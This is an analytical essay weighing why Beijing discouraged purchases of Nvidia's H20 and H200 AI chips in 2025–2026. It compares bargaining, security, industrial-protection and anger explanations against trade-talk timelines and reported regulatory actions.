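Here H is the value of the chips Beijing refuses, B is the value of the better concession it hopes for, and p is how much refusing raises the chance of getting that concession. D is the gain to domestic chipmakers, and S is the reduction in security risk. If the better concession is worth five times as much as the H20s, bargaining alone justifies a refusal only if p is above 20 percentage points. But if D and S together exceed H, Beijing would refuse the chips even with no hope of a concession.

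Beijing's refusal of the H20 is therefore weak evidence of its motive, and its response to the H200 offer in December 2025 is better evidence. Beijing now gave up more by refusing, because the H200 was a much better chip. It could also probably expect to gain less by holding out, because it already had part of what it might have been holding out for. If Beijing was mainly bargaining, it should have become more willing to buy.

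| Motive | What Beijing should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Make its demands known, keep the pressure reversible, ease it after a better offer | Turning away the better offer too |
| Security fears | Press hardest on government users and distrust stronger American chips just as much | Admitting chips for large companies without a technical fix |
| Protecting chipmakers | Press hardest where Chinese chips are good enough, whatever Washington offers | Free access to Nvidia chips that compete with Chinese ones |
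| Anger | Act soon after the insult, then calm down | Similar pressure before the insult or long after it |

### "Fourth best" and "addicted"

The supposed insult came from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. On 15 July 2025, a day after Nvidia announced that it could sell the H20 again, Lutnick explained the decision on CNBC. He said the United States did not sell China its best chips, or its second or third best. "I think fourth best is where we have come out that we're cool," he added, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*.

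Lutnick also described the aim of the sales. As quoted in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, he said the Chinese were "more than capable of building their own" chips, so the United States should stay one step ahead of what they could build and sell them enough that their developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". As Tom's Hardware explains, talk of addiction recalls the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced the drug trade on China and took Hong Kong. Chinese historians often date the country's era of humiliation from that defeat.

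In August the Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials had found the remarks "insulting", and that the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT had then looked for ways to keep companies from buying the H20. The CAC told the largest firms to stop ordering the H20 until it had finished a national security review, according to Engadget's account of the report, while the NDRC asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. The MIIT backed up the CAC's warnings in private, according to Fudzilla's *China turns off Nvidia over loudmouth US trade chief* (2025), the fullest retelling of the report.

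The same report suggests that the insult was only an added motive for efforts already under way. A source close to the regulators said Lutnick's remarks gave the agencies "one more reason to intensify" their efforts to push Chinese chips. Regulators had been advising companies against the H20 since 2024, and the NDRC's energy standard also predated his interview.

Lutnick had publicly described the H20 as a tool for keeping Chinese developers dependent. That gave officials who wanted Huawei to grow a reason to respond, so even the timing of the reaction doesn't show that they acted out of anger. Geopolitechs noted at the time that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as outdated and suggested that its return could curb Huawei's growth.

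Anger could explain why the agencies moved quickly in the summer of 2025, but it does not explain well what came later. Beijing restricted the H200 even though no one considered it a fourth-best chip for China.

### Did Washington trade the H20 for rare earths?

American officials said the H20 was already part of a bargain. China had held back exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need for motors and electronics, but agreed to resume them at trade talks in London in June. Lutnick tied the chip to that agreement in the same CNBC interview, according to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025). "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he told Reuters. The Bloomberg story that Advisor Perspectives republished also quotes him as saying, "As the Chinese deliver their magnets, then the H20s will come off."

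China's Ministry of Commerce disputed this on 18 July. Wang (2025) translates the whole statement in *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says*. The ministry wrote that in early July the United States had lifted the restrictions discussed in London, and that Washington had "now taken the initiative" to announce H20 sales. By this account, both sides had already carried out the London deal before the H20 came up.

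The ministry stopped short of saying that China had never asked for the chip. Trivium China's *China denies asking for Nvidia H20 chip approval* (2025) calls the statement a denial in its headline but more carefully describes it as "implying" that Washington acted alone. Geopolitechs called it a flat denial.

Some of the evidence supports the ministry. The restrictions that Washington lifted in early July reportedly covered chip-design software, ethane and aircraft engines, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry says dialogue, cooperation are right way* (2025). American officials had earlier insisted that the H20 was not open to negotiation. They also had a motive to describe a decision that pleased Nvidia as a concession in exchange for magnets, since lawmakers were likely to object to it.

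The timing of the licences fits both accounts. Bessent said in late July that the magnet problem had been "solved", and the first licences came a little over a week later. But by then Jensen Huang had also met Trump, and Nvidia had agreed to hand over part of its revenue.

Washington may well have counted the H20 as part of the deal while Beijing did not. Beijing's behaviour suggests that it placed little value on the chip. A government that had just traded magnets for the H20 would have been unlikely to summon Nvidia two weeks later and send companies letters discouraging them from buying the chip. Bloomberg similarly concluded that Beijing may never have sought the concession.

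Bargaining could also explain the denial. If Beijing had accepted that allowing H20 sales was a favour, it would have owed Washington a concession or used up some of the credit it had earned by supplying magnets. The ministry avoided both by calling the decision a unilateral American step. In the same statement, it urged Washington to keep removing restrictions and complained about US guidance from May against using Huawei's Ascend chips, but it did not ask for a better Nvidia chip.

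### The request for memory

On 10 August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that they wanted the limits on HBM relaxed as part of a trade deal, before a possible meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. This was the clearest sign of what Beijing wanted, and it came two days before news broke of the letters against the H20. Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025), which carries Reuters' summary, explains that Beijing wanted this because the controls made it harder for companies such as Huawei to develop their own AI chips.

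The best evidence for the bargaining explanation is that Beijing asked Washington to loosen controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) while its own agencies were turning away H20s. The request also makes sense because more HBM would have let Huawei build more chips, whereas more H20s would have helped Chinese AI developers but taken customers from Huawei. One insider told a newspaper that easing the controls would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC", according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025).

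But nothing in the reports connects the two steps. The officials aren't known to have offered to let companies buy H20s if Washington eased its export controls on memory chips, or to have threatened further action if it didn't. They spoke to outside experts, a common way to float an idea without making a formal demand. The sources were anonymous, and neither the White House nor China's foreign ministry responded at first.

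The request also shows that bargaining and protection can be the same policy. A country that wants its own chip industry can keep out foreign chips while asking for foreign components, and it would do both even if it did not expect one to affect the other. If Beijing's real aim was HBM, its later coolness towards the H200 is easier to understand, because Washington had offered better finished chips but kept its limits on HBM.

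### Why the timing proves little

Many of the Chinese steps came close to trade talks, which makes the bargaining explanation look stronger than it is.

| Date | Diplomacy | Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 28–29 July 2025 | Trade talks in Stockholm | The CAC summons Nvidia on 31 July |
| 10–12 August 2025 | Reported HBM request; deadline of the trade truce | News of the letters against the H20 |
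| 14–15 September 2025 | Trade talks in Madrid | Order against the RTX Pro 6000D |
| 9–10 October 2025 | China widens rare-earth controls; Trump threatens new tariffs | News of the customs checks |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in South Korea | News of the rule for state-funded data centres on 5 November |
| 8 December 2025 | No summit | Trump announces H200 sales |
| May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing | Reported import ban on the RTX 5090D V2 |
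| 24 September 2026 | Xi visits Washington | A few companies have received H200s |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 |

The two governments were negotiating so often that almost any step would have come near a meeting or a deadline. From Lutnick's interview on 15 July to 6 November 2025 there were 115 days. Of these, 61 (53%) were within a week of the Stockholm talks, the August truce deadline, the Madrid talks or the leaders' meeting. The summons, the news of the letters and the September order all came that close, and only the news of the customs checks did not. If the four events had happened on random days, the chance of at least three coming that close would be

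4 × 0.53³ × 0.47 + 0.53⁴ ≈ 0.36

The dates would coincide by chance roughly one time in three, so their timing is weak evidence of a plan. Two of the four dates are also just when newspapers published their stories. Officials had already been sending the August letters for weeks, and the customs checks started well before 10 October.

The timing also fits the bargaining explanation poorly. Officials who want to influence talks would normally apply pressure beforehand, but the CAC summoned Nvidia two days after the Stockholm talks ended. It could have been trying to influence the next round, but if pressure either before or after a meeting is taken as evidence of bargaining, no date could count against the explanation.

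Any of the four motives would also have led Chinese officials to act in late July. The US government had blocked H20 sales from April to July, so they didn't need to discourage purchases during that time. Once Washington announced in mid-July that sales would resume, anyone in Beijing who feared the chip, wanted to protect Huawei or hoped for a better offer had to act before large orders went through.

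Chen, the consultant who wrote about the summons at the time, attributed several of these motives to Beijing. He thought it was presenting itself as a buyer that could walk away and reminding Washington that it could adjust access to the Chinese market. But he saw the summons as a political signal mainly for a domestic audience, and he expected companies to keep buying the H20. They bought so few that the campaign seems to have been more than a signal.

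An earlier case shows that a security measure can lead to talks with Washington, whatever its original purpose. After Micron failed China's cybersecurity review in 2023, the dispute led to direct talks between the Chinese government and two senior US politicians, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Senate leader Chuck Schumer, according to Geopolitechs. Chinese officials therefore knew that pressure on an American chip company would get attention in Washington. But Micron still ended up leaving China's server market.

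### From Madrid to the H200 offer

China's order against the RTX Pro 6000D and its antitrust finding against Nvidia both came in the week of the Madrid talks. The order looks weak as leverage, because many companies had already decided against the card and Beijing would gain little bargaining power by refusing it. The order fits better with protecting Chinese chipmakers, because regulators had just concluded that Chinese processors were as good as the Nvidia chips on offer.

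It could still have served as a message that Beijing would not accept an even weaker chip than the H20. Chinese companies were hoping for the B30A, a weakened Blackwell chip, and Trump had suggested that he was open to one. In August, one of the Financial Times' sources had directly linked the earlier guidance to diplomacy, saying that a lot would depend on "trade negotiations and Washington's next moves". The guidance was informal partly in that it left "some room for future changes", according to the source's remarks as quoted by Fudzilla. A government would want that flexibility if it were bargaining, but also if it didn't know how many chips Huawei could make.

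When Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, they agreed to pause several trade measures for a year. China suspended the rare-earth controls it had announced that month, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed chips but not Blackwell.

The deal showed that China had much stronger means of pressure than refusing to buy the H20. A lack of rare-earth magnets can stop American car factories. The loss of Chinese H20 orders cost Nvidia sales that its business elsewhere could replace, and cost the US Treasury its 15% share. That share would have been only $750 million even at the top of Nvidia's forecast for that quarter. Beijing could already bargain with rare earths, so it didn't need the H20 for that purpose, though it could have used both.

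Six days after the leaders met, Reuters reported the guidance requiring new state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips. Beijing was tightening its rules just when relations had improved. If Beijing was bargaining, this would be an odd response to a successful meeting, unless it was dissatisfied with the outcome on chips.

#### Did the refusal produce the offer?

On 8 December Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China. If Beijing had been holding out for a more powerful Nvidia chip, it got one within five months.

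China's refusal to buy the H20 may plausibly have led Washington to offer a better chip. In November Nvidia reported that large H20 orders had never arrived, so permission to sell the chip was worth almost nothing to the company. Washington's 15% share of that quarter's $50 million in H20 sales would have been at most $7.5 million. Anyone in the administration who wanted revenue, or wanted Chinese developers to stay on American technology, now had a reason to offer something better.

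But Nvidia wanted to sell stronger chips to China anyway. Reuters' account in AsiaOne attributes the decision to both the summit and months of lobbying by Huang. China's refusal to buy the weak chip probably strengthened Huang's case, since he could point to it when he lobbied. It is impossible to say how much it helped, because he would have lobbied either way.

Beijing's role in the H200 arrangement is also unclear. Reuters describes it as "negotiated by Washington and Beijing", whereas Trump's announcement said he had informed Xi, who responded positively. A negotiated deal would be good evidence that Beijing had asked for the chip, but Trump merely informing Xi would not. Even if the refusal did lead to a better offer, Beijing may not have intended that result.

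The idea that Beijing objected to paying for the concession hardly fits the size of Washington's cut, which rose to 25%. If that rate applied to all $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 2026, Washington's share was about $600 million, compared with at most $7.5 million from the H20 in the same quarter a year earlier.

### The better chip that Beijing mostly kept out

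Beijing's treatment of the H200 is the hardest fact to explain as bargaining. By November 2026 it had let few of the chips in, and about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. Feng attributes the restrictions to China's drive for self-sufficiency, and Reuters to a wish to depend less on American technology.

The bargaining explanation could still be right if Beijing was holding out for Blackwell chips or HBM. That would mean it was willing to leave its developers short of chips for months in the hope of a further concession. But the refusal did more damage the longer it lasted, and Beijing never publicly demanded Blackwell chips during that time.

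Protecting domestic chipmakers explains the pattern more easily. Officials steered the H200s towards training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and reserved inference for domestic processors. In August 2025 policymakers in Beijing were already discussing a ban on foreign chips for inference, according to Fudzilla, but nobody expected one soon because China couldn't make enough chips. If officials had this division in mind then, before the H200 was on offer, they would not have needed a negotiation with Washington to arrive at it a year later.

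The partial opening of July 2026 also looks more like industrial policy than a reward. Officials were still working out how many chips to allow, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The opening came eleven weeks before Xi's visit to Washington and could also have been a friendly gesture, but the analysts Feng quotes attributed it to a shortage of training capacity in China.

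Explaining the campaign as protection for Chinese chipmakers also has problems. Huawei was selling nearly everything it could make, so keeping the H20 out added little to its sales in the short run. And in 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered millions of RTX Pro 5500 cards. A consistently protective government should have discouraged those orders, as it did with the RTX Pro 6000D. Beijing may still do so. If it lets the cards in, that will suggest it limits protection for its chipmakers to what its AI companies can tolerate.

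Security fears are the weakest explanation for China's decision to allow purchases of the H200. Like the H20, the chip is made by Nvidia, and it passes through the United States for testing before going to the biggest AI developers in China. If officials believed that Washington could switch such chips off, it would be strange to allow them for training the country's most advanced models. However, officials could have judged the risk acceptable for a limited number of chips, and training is easier to isolate from the internet than a public chatbot. Security fears remain a good explanation for the strictest part of the August 2025 guidance, which covered government and national security work.

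#### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, so Beijing had several chances to trade chip purchases for something else. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meetings in Beijing and Washington produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, new bodies for trade and investment, better communication on AI risks and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. The list includes no change to the limits on HBM or Blackwell. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the issues the September meeting left unresolved.

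The meetings also did little for the chips Washington had already approved. Five days before Xi's visit, Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that licensed chips were still not moving four months after the leaders had met in Beijing. ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received some by then, but only a small share of what they were allowed. If Beijing had been saving its approval of the H200 for a summit, it did not use either of the two good opportunities it had.

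In May, China reportedly banned the RTX 5090D V2 while Trump and Huang were in Beijing. Officials using chip imports to win concessions would have had little reason to choose that day. The ban is easier to explain as an attempt to stop buyers from using the card in place of AI chips.

By the Shenzhen meeting in November, Beijing was trying to prevent new restrictions rather than remove old ones. Two days before the leaders met, Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that Washington had just tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said China needed "to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate "night and day" with friendly members of Trump's team.

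Beijing's leverage again came from minerals. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, and its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the new American rule. Refusing to buy chips would have been a strange threat then, since many in Congress hoped to end the sales altogether.

The American rule also shows why the date of a measure may not reveal its purpose. It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who sat beside Trump at the talks, ran two of the departments that helped draft it. Officials in Beijing attributed it to divisions within the administration, according to Garcia Herrero. Beijing could likewise take a hostile step on the day of a friendly summit because its own officials disagree.

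### Agencies with different aims

There is some evidence that Chinese officials disagreed. Fudzilla, citing the Financial Times, reports that the commerce and foreign ministries took a friendlier line towards Nvidia in 2025 while the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT were discouraging purchases. Commerce Minister Wang Wentao received Huang in Beijing on 17 July, according to Wang, and the CAC summoned Nvidia two weeks later.

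Each agency's behaviour fits its job, whether data security, industrial development or trade talks. The agencies could have agreed to discourage purchases of the H20 for different reasons, so "Beijing" may not have had a single aim. The source who called Lutnick's speech "one more reason" was describing a coalition of regulators, which also suggests more than one motive.

The friendly and hostile agencies could also have been working together, with the Commerce Ministry offering Washington relief from the CAC's pressure. If so, the pressure should have eased once the trade negotiators got results. It did not ease after the leaders met in October 2025, and it eased only slightly after the H200 offer. Real disagreement between the agencies, or a shared policy that put trade talks second, explains this better than a coordinated bargaining tactic.

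Protecting Chinese chipmakers was most likely the main motive, and Lutnick's remarks probably made the agencies act faster and more harshly. The chance to bargain was probably a secondary benefit that officials took care to preserve by not publishing their rules. This judgement is based on outward behaviour, and a single reliable report of Beijing offering to admit Nvidia's chips in return for HBM would change it considerably.

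The H200s in Hong Kong could still provide evidence of bargaining. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and the trade truce expires a few weeks later. Nvidia would first have to resume shipping, but if Beijing then released a large part of the stock in exchange for looser limits on memory, the bargaining explanation would be much more plausible than it is now.
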